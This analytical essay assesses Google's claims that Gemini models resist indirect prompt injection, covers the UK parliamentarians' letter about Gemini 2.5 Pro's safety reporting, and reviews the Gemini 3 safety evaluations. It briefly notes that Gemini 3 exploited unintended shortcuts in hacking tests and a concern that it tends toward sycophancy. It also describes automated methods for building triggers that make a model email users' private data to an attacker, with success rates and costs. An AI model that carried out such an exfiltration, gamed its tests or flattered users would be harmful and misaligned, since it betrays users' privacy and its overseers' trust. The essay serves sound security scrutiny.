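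Shi and colleagues write $x_{user}$ for the user's request, $d_{priv}$ for the private information and $x_{adv}$ for the trigger. With a few more symbols, the attacker's objective is

$$\max_{x_{adv}} \; \Pr_{(x_{user},\, d_{priv}) \sim D}\Big[\, M(x_{user},\, d_{priv},\, x_{adv}) = f(a,\, d_{priv}) \,\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, and $M(\ldots)$ is the action it takes given everything in the brackets. $D$ is the range of conversations the trigger might appear in. The attacker wants to exploit the function $f$, which in this case sends an email, and $a$ is the attacker's address. So $f(a, d_{priv})$ is a call that sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker looks for the trigger that maximizes $\Pr$, the probability of that call over conversations drawn from $D$.

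The attack success rate is an estimate of this probability. The researchers run a finished trigger on conversations not used to build it and measure the share in which the private detail leaks. Google used 500 such conversations for the figures in the technical report, so a rate of 53.6% means the detail leaked in 268 of them.

The check is objective and easy to repeat, but it detects only one kind of harm. If a planted instruction made Gemini write a false summary or delete a file, the test would still record the attack as a failure.

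### How the attacks worked

Writing triggers by hand is slow, so the researchers automated it with three main methods. Each starts with a weak trigger and repeatedly improves it based on the model's responses.

- **Actor Critic** uses a second AI model to write triggers in ordinary language. The target model returns the probability that each one would succeed, and the second model revises its attempt accordingly.
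- **Beam Search** starts with a plain request and adds random pieces of text to the end. It keeps the additions that raise the probability of success and throws away the rest.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** also searches for triggers in ordinary language, often using role play or other invented situations. It sees only the target's written answers, not the probabilities.

TAP therefore needs the least access to the model, which makes it the closest of the three to what an outsider could do. It was also the most effective against Gemini 2.0, succeeding nearly every time in almost all settings, usually with no more than a few thousand queries. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful trigger against Gemini 2.0 Flash costs less than $10 to build.

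They tried the attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 with three types of private information, two trigger formats, and two functions (sending email and creating a calendar event). In every combination, at least one method found a trigger that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Password reset tokens were harder to steal than passport or social security numbers, probably because the model had to copy about 65 characters correctly instead of ten or fewer.

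### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Shi and colleagues tried eight ways of adding protection around Gemini 2.0. Four changed the prompt, for instance by marking or paraphrasing the untrusted text. The other four were meant to detect attacks, for instance by having a model judge whether the response made sense given the user's request.

In the first round the researchers ran a static test, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. They used triggers built against the undefended model, and most of the defences still did poorly. One filter looked for improbable strings of text. Even when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless material, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter was unlikely to catch Actor Critic or TAP, because their triggers read like normal prose.

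The exception was a warning not to expose the user's private information, placed after the retrieved text. A similar instruction placed before the retrieved text was much less effective, so the instruction's position seems to matter a lot.

In the second round, the researchers rebuilt the triggers with each defence in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of eight defences and three methods. Google DeepMind concludes in its blog post that defences tested only against static attacks offer "a false sense of security". The post describes spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, as a successful defence that adaptive attacks later weakened, but the paper lists it among the three prompt changes that were "only marginally successful" even against static attacks.

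In the other eight combinations, the static triggers did better, which is odd because an attacker who knows more should not do worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can interfere with the search for a good trigger without making the model harder to fool. If so, a low success rate may mean only that the search failed, and that possibility also applies to some of the Gemini 2.5 results.

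### Training Gemini to ignore planted instructions

The new approach behind Google's claim was to train the model itself, which Google DeepMind calls "model hardening". The researchers generated many conversations with varied tools and private information, then used the automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful triggers and inserted them into the conversations.

The researchers also needed an example of what the model should have done for each successful attack. They obtained these examples by adding the warning to the prompt, running the model again and keeping the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier removed answers that still showed signs of obeying the trigger, leaving those in which the model did what the user had asked, such as summarising the email. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and used reinforcement learning on attack examples, in effect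 teaching the model to behave as if the warning were always there.

The test used different conversations and private details from the training data. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar test shows how well the training carried over to a new tool.

The researchers also wanted to show that the training had not made the model less useful. They report that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, level with other leading models, on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. This is decent evidence that the training did not ruin the model, but people comparing chat answers would be unlikely to notice if it had become worse at following legitimate instructions in a document.

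### Results by scenario

Shi and colleagues then attacked Gemini 2.5 with new triggers built specifically against it and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. All of these tests used passport numbers, and the model had no outside defences.

| Scenario | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 | Fall in points | Queries needed, 2.0 | Queries needed, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
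| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 | 125,188 | did not succeed |

Gemini 2.5 did better in all six comparisons, so the claim has real support. The researchers report an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points. The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to about 42%, a relative reduction of slightly more than half.

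However, about three fifths of the total improvement comes from Beam Search, which was never the attacker's best method. Without it, the average attack success rate falls only from about 91% to 62%. An attacker can choose the method that works best. In the calendar scenario that is TAP, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time, so the hardened model was in practice almost as vulnerable there as its predecessor.

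SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* bases the "most secure" claim on the email result for TAP, which fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. It argues that security can realistically aim only to make attacks harder and more expensive. That standard is reasonable, and the email result meets it, since an attacker would need to target about two users to succeed against one. But Google had used the email function in training, and the calendar result comes close to failing the same standard.

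The query counts also give little sign that building an attack became more expensive. TAP needed fewer queries to build its best trigger against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0 in both scenarios. The drop may not mean much, because the counts depend partly on when the search happened to find a good trigger.

The near-zero results for Beam Search may be misleadingly low. Training that disrupted the search would produce such results, and the researchers suspected some defences for Gemini 2.0 of doing this. Beam Search also had a 63.8% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so hardening does not defeat it in general.

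### Why 92% to 18% is the weaker evidence

The white paper also contains a result more favourable to Gemini 2.5. Before running the adaptive attacks, the researchers collected 1,799 prompts containing triggers they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

The results differ mainly because the old triggers exploited weaknesses particular to Gemini 2.0. Their poor performance against Gemini 2.5 is little evidence of how hard the new model is to attack. In the adaptive tests, the attacker starts again and studies the new model. Shi and colleagues write that without these tests they "would have incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

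The scenarios were also different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The static test was broader, covering all three types of private information and five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data. It is useful evidence about attackers who reuse old triggers without testing them on the new model, as many real attackers may do.

Still, the adaptive results are better support for the "most secure" claim, because security depends on what a determined attacker can do. They support a more modest version of the claim: Gemini 2.5 was harder to hijack than Gemini 2.0, but an attacker willing to run a few thousand queries could still succeed about half the time by email and nearly always through a calendar event. To its credit, Google left the 92% and 18% figures out of its announcement.

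### Flash and Pro

Google made the claim for a "family", but the white paper's Gemini 2.5 figures cover only Flash, the smaller model. Google published the first figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro 28 days later, in the technical report. The table below gives these results for the email scenario. Google published the rates for the 2.0 and 2.5 models and the change from Gemini 1.5, and the 1.5 rates are calculated from those figures.

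| Attack method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Highest of the three | 96.2% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

The bottom row, which shows results for the attacker's best method, is the most relevant for security. By that measure, both 2.5 models were harder to hijack than every older model in the table. The results for individual methods are more mixed. Actor Critic, for example, succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and much weaker model.

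Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave no result for Gemini 2.0 Pro, just as it had in the ordinary safety scores. The claim that the Pro model was the most secure "to date" therefore lacks a published comparison with its immediate predecessor, though Gemini 2.0 Pro was probably easier to attack than 2.5 Pro, given how badly 2.0 Flash did.

The figures for 2.5 Flash match the white paper's to the decimal place. Repeated searches for triggers would normally give slightly different results. Google's two sets of figures for Gemini 2.0, for instance, differ by as much as 7.6 points for Beam Search. So Google probably reused the white paper's numbers rather than attacking the final version again.

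The researchers found that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. In the technical report, TAP's success rate rose by 16.2 points from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, which Google attributes to the newer model's greater capability. Google also says 2.0 Flash-Lite probably resisted some attacks better than 2.0 Flash because it was less capable, not because it was more resilient. Shi and colleagues likewise think Gemini 2.5's extra capability offset some of the benefit of training, especially against TAP.

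Google applies the same explanation to the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, writing that Pro's capabilities "still constrain our mitigations". This fits the results for Actor Critic and Beam Search, which both succeeded more often against Pro. It doesn't fit TAP, the method that Google links most closely to capability, which succeeded 53.6% of the time against Flash but only 30.8% against Pro. Google does not comment on this reversal. Capability probably matters, but these results do not show that a stronger model is always easier to hijack.

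Google also gave outside groups access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and part of their work covered indirect prompt injection. They looked for weaknesses in function calls and for subjects on which the model was easier to hijack. The groups did not test Flash or the final version of Pro, and Google described their tests without publishing success rates. The published evidence for the claim is therefore Google's own.

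### The safeguards around the model

The tests measured Gemini without any surrounding defences, which is the right way to test a claim about a model. The results probably overstate the danger to someone using Gemini in Gmail, where an attack also has to get past other defences.

In the white paper's calendar scenario, TAP succeeded against the hardened Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time, and adding the warning to the prompt cut the rate to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the same attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older, unhardened Gemini 2.0. So in this scenario a short instruction protected the old model far better than special training protected the new one, although the two together worked best.

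The warning is a blanket instruction not to pass on private information, so a model given it may refuse even when the user wants the information shared, for example when a travel agent needs a passport number. This is one reason Google could not just add the warning everywhere instead of training the model.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) lists five safeguards for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs.

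- Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions and remove them before Gemini answers. Google was still introducing these in June.
- Security instructions around the retrieved text remind the model to stick to the user's task, much like the warning in the white paper.
- Gemini does not display images from outside addresses and removes suspicious links, because an attacker can use either to carry data out.
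- Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- When a defence stops an attack, the user gets a notice with a link to more information.

Unlike the others, the third and fourth safeguards can work even when the trigger has completely fooled the model. If Gemini needs the user's confirmation before it sends an email, the user has a chance to see that the address is wrong. Confirmation is less useful for someone who approves everything, and Google requires it only for certain actions.

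Google did not say how often injections got through all five safeguards. The only success rate in the post, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, is for ordinary malicious email. The safeguards also may not protect people who use Gemini through other companies' software. Google made its 20 May claim in a post addressed largely to developers, and a developer who builds an email assistant on Gemini gets the hardened model but has to add many of the surrounding defences.

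Google has since extended the approach to its Chrome browser, where Gemini can act on web pages for the user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to all such browsers and notes that even a user review could contain a planted instruction. According to Google Cloud, Chrome's defences include a separate, isolated model called the User Alignment Critic. Its design partly follows CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project on keeping untrusted data from steering an AI agent's actions.

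Shi and colleagues write that their training method will not make the model immune to indirect prompt injection, and Google DeepMind's post repeats the point. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's teams now collect new attacks from their own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generate variations on them, and use the results to update the defences and retrain the models.

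Gavish also says that Google tests whether a defence works by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off, and comparing the results. The post does not include these figures, which would show how secure Gemini is for the people who use it in those products.

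## The letter from 60 UK parliamentarians

Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August 2025 of breaking the promises Google had made in Seoul. Their open letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro five months earlier. PauseAI UK organised the letter. It is the British arm of a campaign group that wants companies to pause development of the most powerful AI.

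PauseAI had been making the same complaint since June. On 30 June, it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, where it had expected more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls the protest the group's biggest yet.

On 24 June an MP asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. A second question, on 2 July, was about the secretary's assessment of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave the same reply to both. She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, UK AISI was in "ongoing discussions" with the major developers, and ministers welcomed Google's recent framework and its plans to publish safety cases.

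Clark offered no assessment and did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro. UK AISI is part of the department Clark was answering for, so the department could easily have found out whether the institute had received the model. The public learned this from Google eight weeks later.

### Who signed, and why they chose Google

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, three more than when the press first reported it. PauseAI's volunteers gathered support for it by emailing their MPs. The signatories are 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to PauseAI UK, they come from more than ten political parties, and four civil society organisations also back the letter.

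"60 UK parliamentarians" is accurate but may give the wrong impression, since fewer than a quarter of the signatories sit in the House of Commons. The best-known signatories are from the Lords and include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary; Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Kidron's statement supporting the letter was one of the more specific. She wanted to know the timeline of the testing and who the testers were, because in her view voluntary promises work only if they are transparent.

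Other companies had similar lapses. xAI, for instance, had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released that July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about those cases too but focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the UK had co-hosted the summit at which Google signed the commitments.

It was reasonable for a British campaign to choose a company because it was nearby, but that means the choice is not evidence that Google was the worst offender. Google also had a better reputation for safety than xAI, so people were more likely to learn something new from a complaint against it.

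Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for real regulation. PauseAI wrote in its background note for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that holding Google to account would make it easier to pass AI laws.

### The charges and the demands

The signatories called the release a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google released the model without a safety report and that the card it eventually published was minimal. Google had also not told journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in the testing. The signatories wrote that the card appeared "a month later", though it took 22 days.

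The parliamentarians also rejected Google's defence that the model was experimental. If anyone on the internet can use a model, they argued, the company has deployed it "in every meaningful sense". They cited warnings about human extinction from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which explain their alarm but are irrelevant to whether Google kept its word.

They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

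1. Define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety reports of all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups are involved in testing the model, and exactly when they test it.

The signatories' second demand did not require a report on the day of release, so Google could have met it by promising one within, say, 30 days. Allowing a delay has some merit, because a same-day rule could push a safety team to rush its tests or to put the report ahead of more important work. A fixed delay would at least let outsiders know when a report was overdue.

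The third demand, by contrast, goes further than anything Google signed in Seoul. Commitment VIII requires a company to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, but not to give names or dates.

### Google's answer

In response to the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google puts its models through "rigorous safety checks" during development, and that UK AISI and other outside groups had carried out some of those checks on Gemini 2.5. Google gave Nolan the same statement for Fortune and added that it stood by its testing and reporting. Hassabis does not seem to have answered the signatories publicly. PauseAI UK has added names to the letter's web page since publication but has not posted a reply there.

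Google also told TIME what it had not told reporters in April: it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), the security company Dreadnode, and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after the 25 March release.

Google's spokesperson described UK AISI's checks as "part of our development process", but the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro when UK AISI got it. Both statements can be true only if development continued after 25 March, and Google considered that it did. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch in April that an experimental release was a limited one, meant for collecting feedback and improving the model before its production launch. She said Google would publish a card at that launch, covering tests it had already run.

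On that view, the real deployment would be the production launch, and UK AISI may well have tested the model before then. The argument is weak because the trial was no longer "limited", whatever Google had planned. According to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's comments, explaining on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The Seoul text does not define "deployment", and the signatories' definition is much closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

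Croft saw the late report as a matter of priorities. He asked in TIME how much of Google's AI investment was going to public safety and how much to computing power.

### Did Google break Commitment I?

The signatories relied mainly on the missing report to argue that Google had breached Commitment I, which requires a developer to assess a model's risks before deploying it. But the commitment sets no deadline for publishing the results. Google said in April that it had tested the model before deploying it, and its critics have not shown that this was false.

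The Seoul text's passage on public reporting as best practice also doesn't say when to publish. Most people would still expect a report around the time they can start using the model, because it helps them little later. If Google planned to publish later than that, it could have said so when it signed. This is a good argument that Google led people to expect timely reports, but it does not make late publication a breach of the wording.

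PauseAI's background note is more careful here than the letter. It accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of Commitment I, on the grounds that the first safety report came almost a month after the release and did not mention any outside testing.

Commitment I is also loosely worded on outside testing, since companies "should" consider outside results only "as appropriate". UK AISI is not part of Google's home government, although it could count as an independent evaluator or as a body the US government considers suitable. Google could release a model before UK AISI had seen it without breaking the letter of the commitment.

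Google may still have broken the spirit of the commitments, and the late access is stronger evidence of that than the late report. Tests that start after a release can lead to better safeguards, but they cannot affect the decision to release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had provided earlier generations of Gemini to the institute for evaluation, so the late access was also a change from its earlier practice.

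The signatories could not use this evidence because Google disclosed the timing only when TIME asked about their letter. They had complained that Google would not say whether UK AISI was involved. UK AISI did not have the model before the public did, so the letter understated the case against Google.

Google gave TIME no dates for Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis, so they may have had the model earlier than UK AISI. It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before 25 March.

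Neither the letter nor PauseAI's note covers what may be the more serious problem under Commitment I. Google has never made clear whether it finished its own tests for dangerous capabilities before 25 March, and it may have relied on its results for Gemini 2.0. That would have been an assessment of a kind, and Commitment I does not prescribe any particular test. But the commitment also says that an assessment should consider the model's capabilities, and tests of a weaker model are a poor guide to those. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to have crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. If Google relied on the Gemini 2.0 results to release it, that would be the closest the company came to breaking the wording of Commitment I.

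### Did Google break Commitments VII and VIII?

The charge under Commitment VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. The table shows what Google had disclosed about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Nothing about outside testers | 0 |
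| 9 April | Had still not answered Fortune's questions about the UK and US government institutes | 15 |
| 16 April | First model card, with no mention of outside testers | 22 |
| 28 April | Updated card, mentioning outside testers without naming them | 34 |
| 17 June | Technical report describing some of the outside tests, again without names | 84 |
| 29 August | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, named to TIME | 157 |

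PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, because Google did not say whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. In Google's defence, Commitment VIII has no deadline, and a company could read it as asking for a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a new one for each model. The phrase "explain how" also does not obviously require names, and Google gave some explanation from 28 April.

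None of these defences deals with the question about governments. Commitment VIII lists governments as its first example of an outside actor, and Google could have answered Fortune in a sentence. The words "if at all" even allowed it to say that no government had tested the model yet. Google took 157 days to answer. Since the commitment has no deadline, "explicit" is perhaps a little strong, but on any ordinary reading Google was not keeping its promise during those months.

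Google might also have had reasons for discretion. Commitment VII has an exception for risky or commercially sensitive details, and the British government treats UK AISI's access to particular models as sensitive. However, Google did not rely on this exception in its statements to TIME and Fortune. It also named the institute and three other testers as soon as the letter drew attention to the matter, which suggests that the names were not very sensitive in April.

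Google's answer of 29 August, emailed to a magazine, was only partial. It omitted when each group had tested the model and what UK AISI had found. Commitment VIII also covers the role of outsiders in judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, which Google's statement did not mention.

### What followed in Parliament

As a candidate in 2024, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By the time of the letter he was technology secretary, and TIME noted reports that the government had delayed its plans for regulation to fit better with the Trump administration's approach. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in July 2025, when asked about compulsory testing before release, Clark had still promised that the government would bring forward AI legislation.

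On 20 October another MP asked about the effect of making such tests compulsory. Kanishka Narayan, now answering for the department, replied eight days later that UK AISI tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan did not repeat the promise of legislation. In the Lords in January 2026, the government said that existing regulators would oversee AI using the institute's findings, Westminster Brief reports. The signatories gained no legal backing for their demands in the months after the letter.

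One of the parliamentarians, Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) shows that Narayan replied for the government. Debates there let MPs press a minister for answers, but they do not end in a vote on the topic.

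Meanwhile, by the end of December, the government and Google DeepMind had a non-binding memorandum of understanding that would give British scientists priority access to the company's AI tools, according to a Lords answer on Parallel Parliament. The memorandum also provided for closer research with UK AISI on safety and security. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that this would include a fuller exchange of technical information about what frontier models can do. The exchange could make UK AISI better informed, but would not by itself give the public any information.

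In January 2026, an MP who assumed that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that, for commercial and security reasons, the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing or can access, though the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the MP was right about Gemini 3, Google had changed the practice that did it most damage in August. Given Narayan's reply, the public depends on the companies for the names and dates that the signatories sought in their third demand.

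On 21 January 2026 Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Two of the letter's signatories, Baroness Kennedy and Sir Desmond Swayne, sit on the committee. Swayne had said in support of the letter that Google must "come clean" about its safety testing. Nobody at the hearing asked about the letter, the Seoul commitments or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, is misdated 2025.

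Swayne asked instead whether people should be able to tell when a service uses AI. Walden answered that Google had "traditionally been a leader on transparency" and gave model cards as one example. Nobody brought up the late model card. Kennedy pressed Walden on who should pay when AI gives false information. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee and attended as a guest, thanked Google for seeming readier than some AI companies to hold itself accountable. Votes in the Commons repeatedly interrupted the session and left little time for follow-up. Still, the two signatories could question a Google executive in public less than five months after the letter, and they asked about other subjects.

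Another MP, Tom Gordon, did ask how Google was managing the risk of human extinction, which many constituents had written to him about. Walden pointed to the company's papers on artificial general intelligence and on its framework for severe risks, and said that it identifies and tests for risks before and after launch. Walden described Google's general process but not what it had done before a particular release.

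Westminster Brief reports that in May 2026 a minister told the Commons that UK AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. If the minister meant every model, Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts the claim. The minister more likely meant that each company had worked with the institute before at least one release, as Google did with earlier Gemini models.

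## Gemini 3 and the claim of "our most secure model yet"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the parliamentarians' letter. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) called it "our most secure model yet" and wrote that it had undergone "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". They said it showed "reduced sycophancy, increased resistance to prompt injections and improved protection against misuse via cyberattacks". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

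In May, Google tied "most secure" to indirect prompt injection and published attack success rates the same day. In November, it made the claim without stating its basis. It listed improvements in a separate sentence, and one of them, reduced sycophancy, is not a security matter as Google's researchers use the term.

With the launch, Google published a model card and a report on its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) tests. The table shows what evidence these documents and the launch post give for each claim.

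| Claim | Evidence published | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Most secure model yet | Card: less vulnerable to jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| Most comprehensive safety evaluations | FSF report: tests in five risk areas, all with some outside testing | Many results, but no comparison with the testing of earlier models |
| Less sycophancy | Launch post only | None |
| More resistance to prompt injection | FSF report: a list of defences | None |
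| Better protection against misuse for cyberattacks | FSF report: hacking tests and a description of safeguards | 11 of 12 hard tasks solved, up from 6, which measures the model's skill and not the protection |

### Published on the day of release

Google did not announce the fixed timeline that the parliamentarians had asked for, but this time it published the model card and FSF report without delay. The Stack, a technology news site, linked to the FSF report and quoted from it in its launch-day article. The card appeared slightly early, and Android Authority reported that an X user had spotted it before Google's announcement. Someone who saved a copy noted that Google had published the card and then taken it down, and gave the time as 13:16 Central European Time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had waited 22 days for a card and 34 days for any FSF results.

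Google called the new model a "preview", although anyone with the Gemini app could use it that day. In April it had said that a fuller report would follow the final release of the Gemini 2.5 family. For Gemini 3, Google published the full report at the preview stage and also dropped the "experimental" label it had used to excuse the earlier delay.

Google also held back Deep Think, the model's enhanced reasoning mode, to allow more time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers. The current copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as available and reports that its safety results were consistent with the ordinary model's. Google probably added this after the launch, but Google DeepMind's index still dates the card 18 November. The index is therefore good evidence that a card existed on launch day, but not of what it contained then.

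### Prompt injection and sycophancy

Hassabis and colleagues referred readers to the model card for more safety information. The card's eight numbered pages do not mention prompt injection. Its closest support for "most secure" is a line about jailbreaks, which Google DeepMind lists as one of the model's two main risks. The line describes jailbreak vulnerability as improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but "still an open research problem", and gives no success rate for either model.

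Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has only one short paragraph and a passing remark on prompt injection in its 25 numbered pages. The paragraph only lists the five safeguards that Google had described in June, five months before Gemini 3 came out, so it is not evidence that Gemini 3 was harder to hijack than its predecessor.

Google could have tested its claim by running the automated attacks it had used on Gemini 2.5 Pro against Gemini 3 Pro and publishing the results next to the old ones. It may have run these attacks privately and found a real improvement, and outsiders have since run their own tests. But on launch day nobody outside Google could check the claim, and Google did not explain why it had published less than in May.

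Security also mattered more than before. On the same day, Hassabis and colleagues announced Gemini Agent, which can organise a subscriber's Gmail inbox, and Antigravity, a tool in which AI agents work directly in a programmer's editor, terminal and browser.

The sycophancy claim has even less support. Google wrote elsewhere in the launch post that Gemini 3 trades "cliché and flattery for genuine insight", but neither the card nor the FSF report mentions sycophancy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both documents in *Gemini 3*. His impression was that the model was prone to "glazing" (flattery) and to giving users answers it predicts they will approve of. A reader commented that Gemini 3 had done slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Spiral-Bench, a public test of sycophancy, though its result was only middling. Google claimed an improvement over its earlier models, so both Google and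 Mowshowitz could be right.

### Misuse for cyberattacks

The FSF report shows how useful Gemini 3 Pro could be to an attacker. Google DeepMind gave it the 12 hardest tasks from the benchmark it had used for Gemini 2.5, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the best Gemini 2.5 result.

A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts. A model that succeeds only 3% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing that test, since

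$$1 - 0.97^{75} \approx 0.90$$

Solving 11 of 12 tasks therefore doesn't mean that the model can solve them reliably, though an attacker can often try repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had 100 attempts at each task, so extra attempts don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better. Extra tools might explain some of the improvement, because Google let Gemini 3 Pro search the web and take more steps per attempt. Google warned that the results were not strictly comparable.

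On two of the 11 tasks, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved both properly, so they counted both as solved. That is the cautious choice for measuring hacking skill, but Zvi found the result more troubling because the model had in effect hacked the tests themselves.

The results put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had been. To decide whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google used 13 new tasks that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL. These results were preliminary, and Google gave no detail on how far the model got. Zvi objected that Google was relying on a new test it had not shown anyone, just as the model was passing the old one. He thought that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial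 help. Still, failing all 13 tasks is meaningful evidence that the model cannot carry out an attack alone. It is weaker evidence about how much time the model could save a skilled human attacker, which is the kind of help the CCL covers.

Google's claim was about protection, and a more skilled model can still be better protected. According to the report, Google trains and filters the model to refuse concrete help with an attack, while allowing it to discuss defensive coding and publicly known exploits. Google assessed that these safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but it published no refusal rates and no measure of how often jailbreaks defeated them, for this model or for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers therefore can't check whether protection improved, though they can see that the model's skill increased.

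### The range of safety tests

The launch post's best-supported claim is the one about comprehensive evaluations. The FSF report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL in any of them. Google had added manipulation since the Gemini 2.5 card, and Zvi praised the company for including it when other major laboratories did not treat it as a top-level threat.

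For the manipulation study, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured whether people changed their opinions and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

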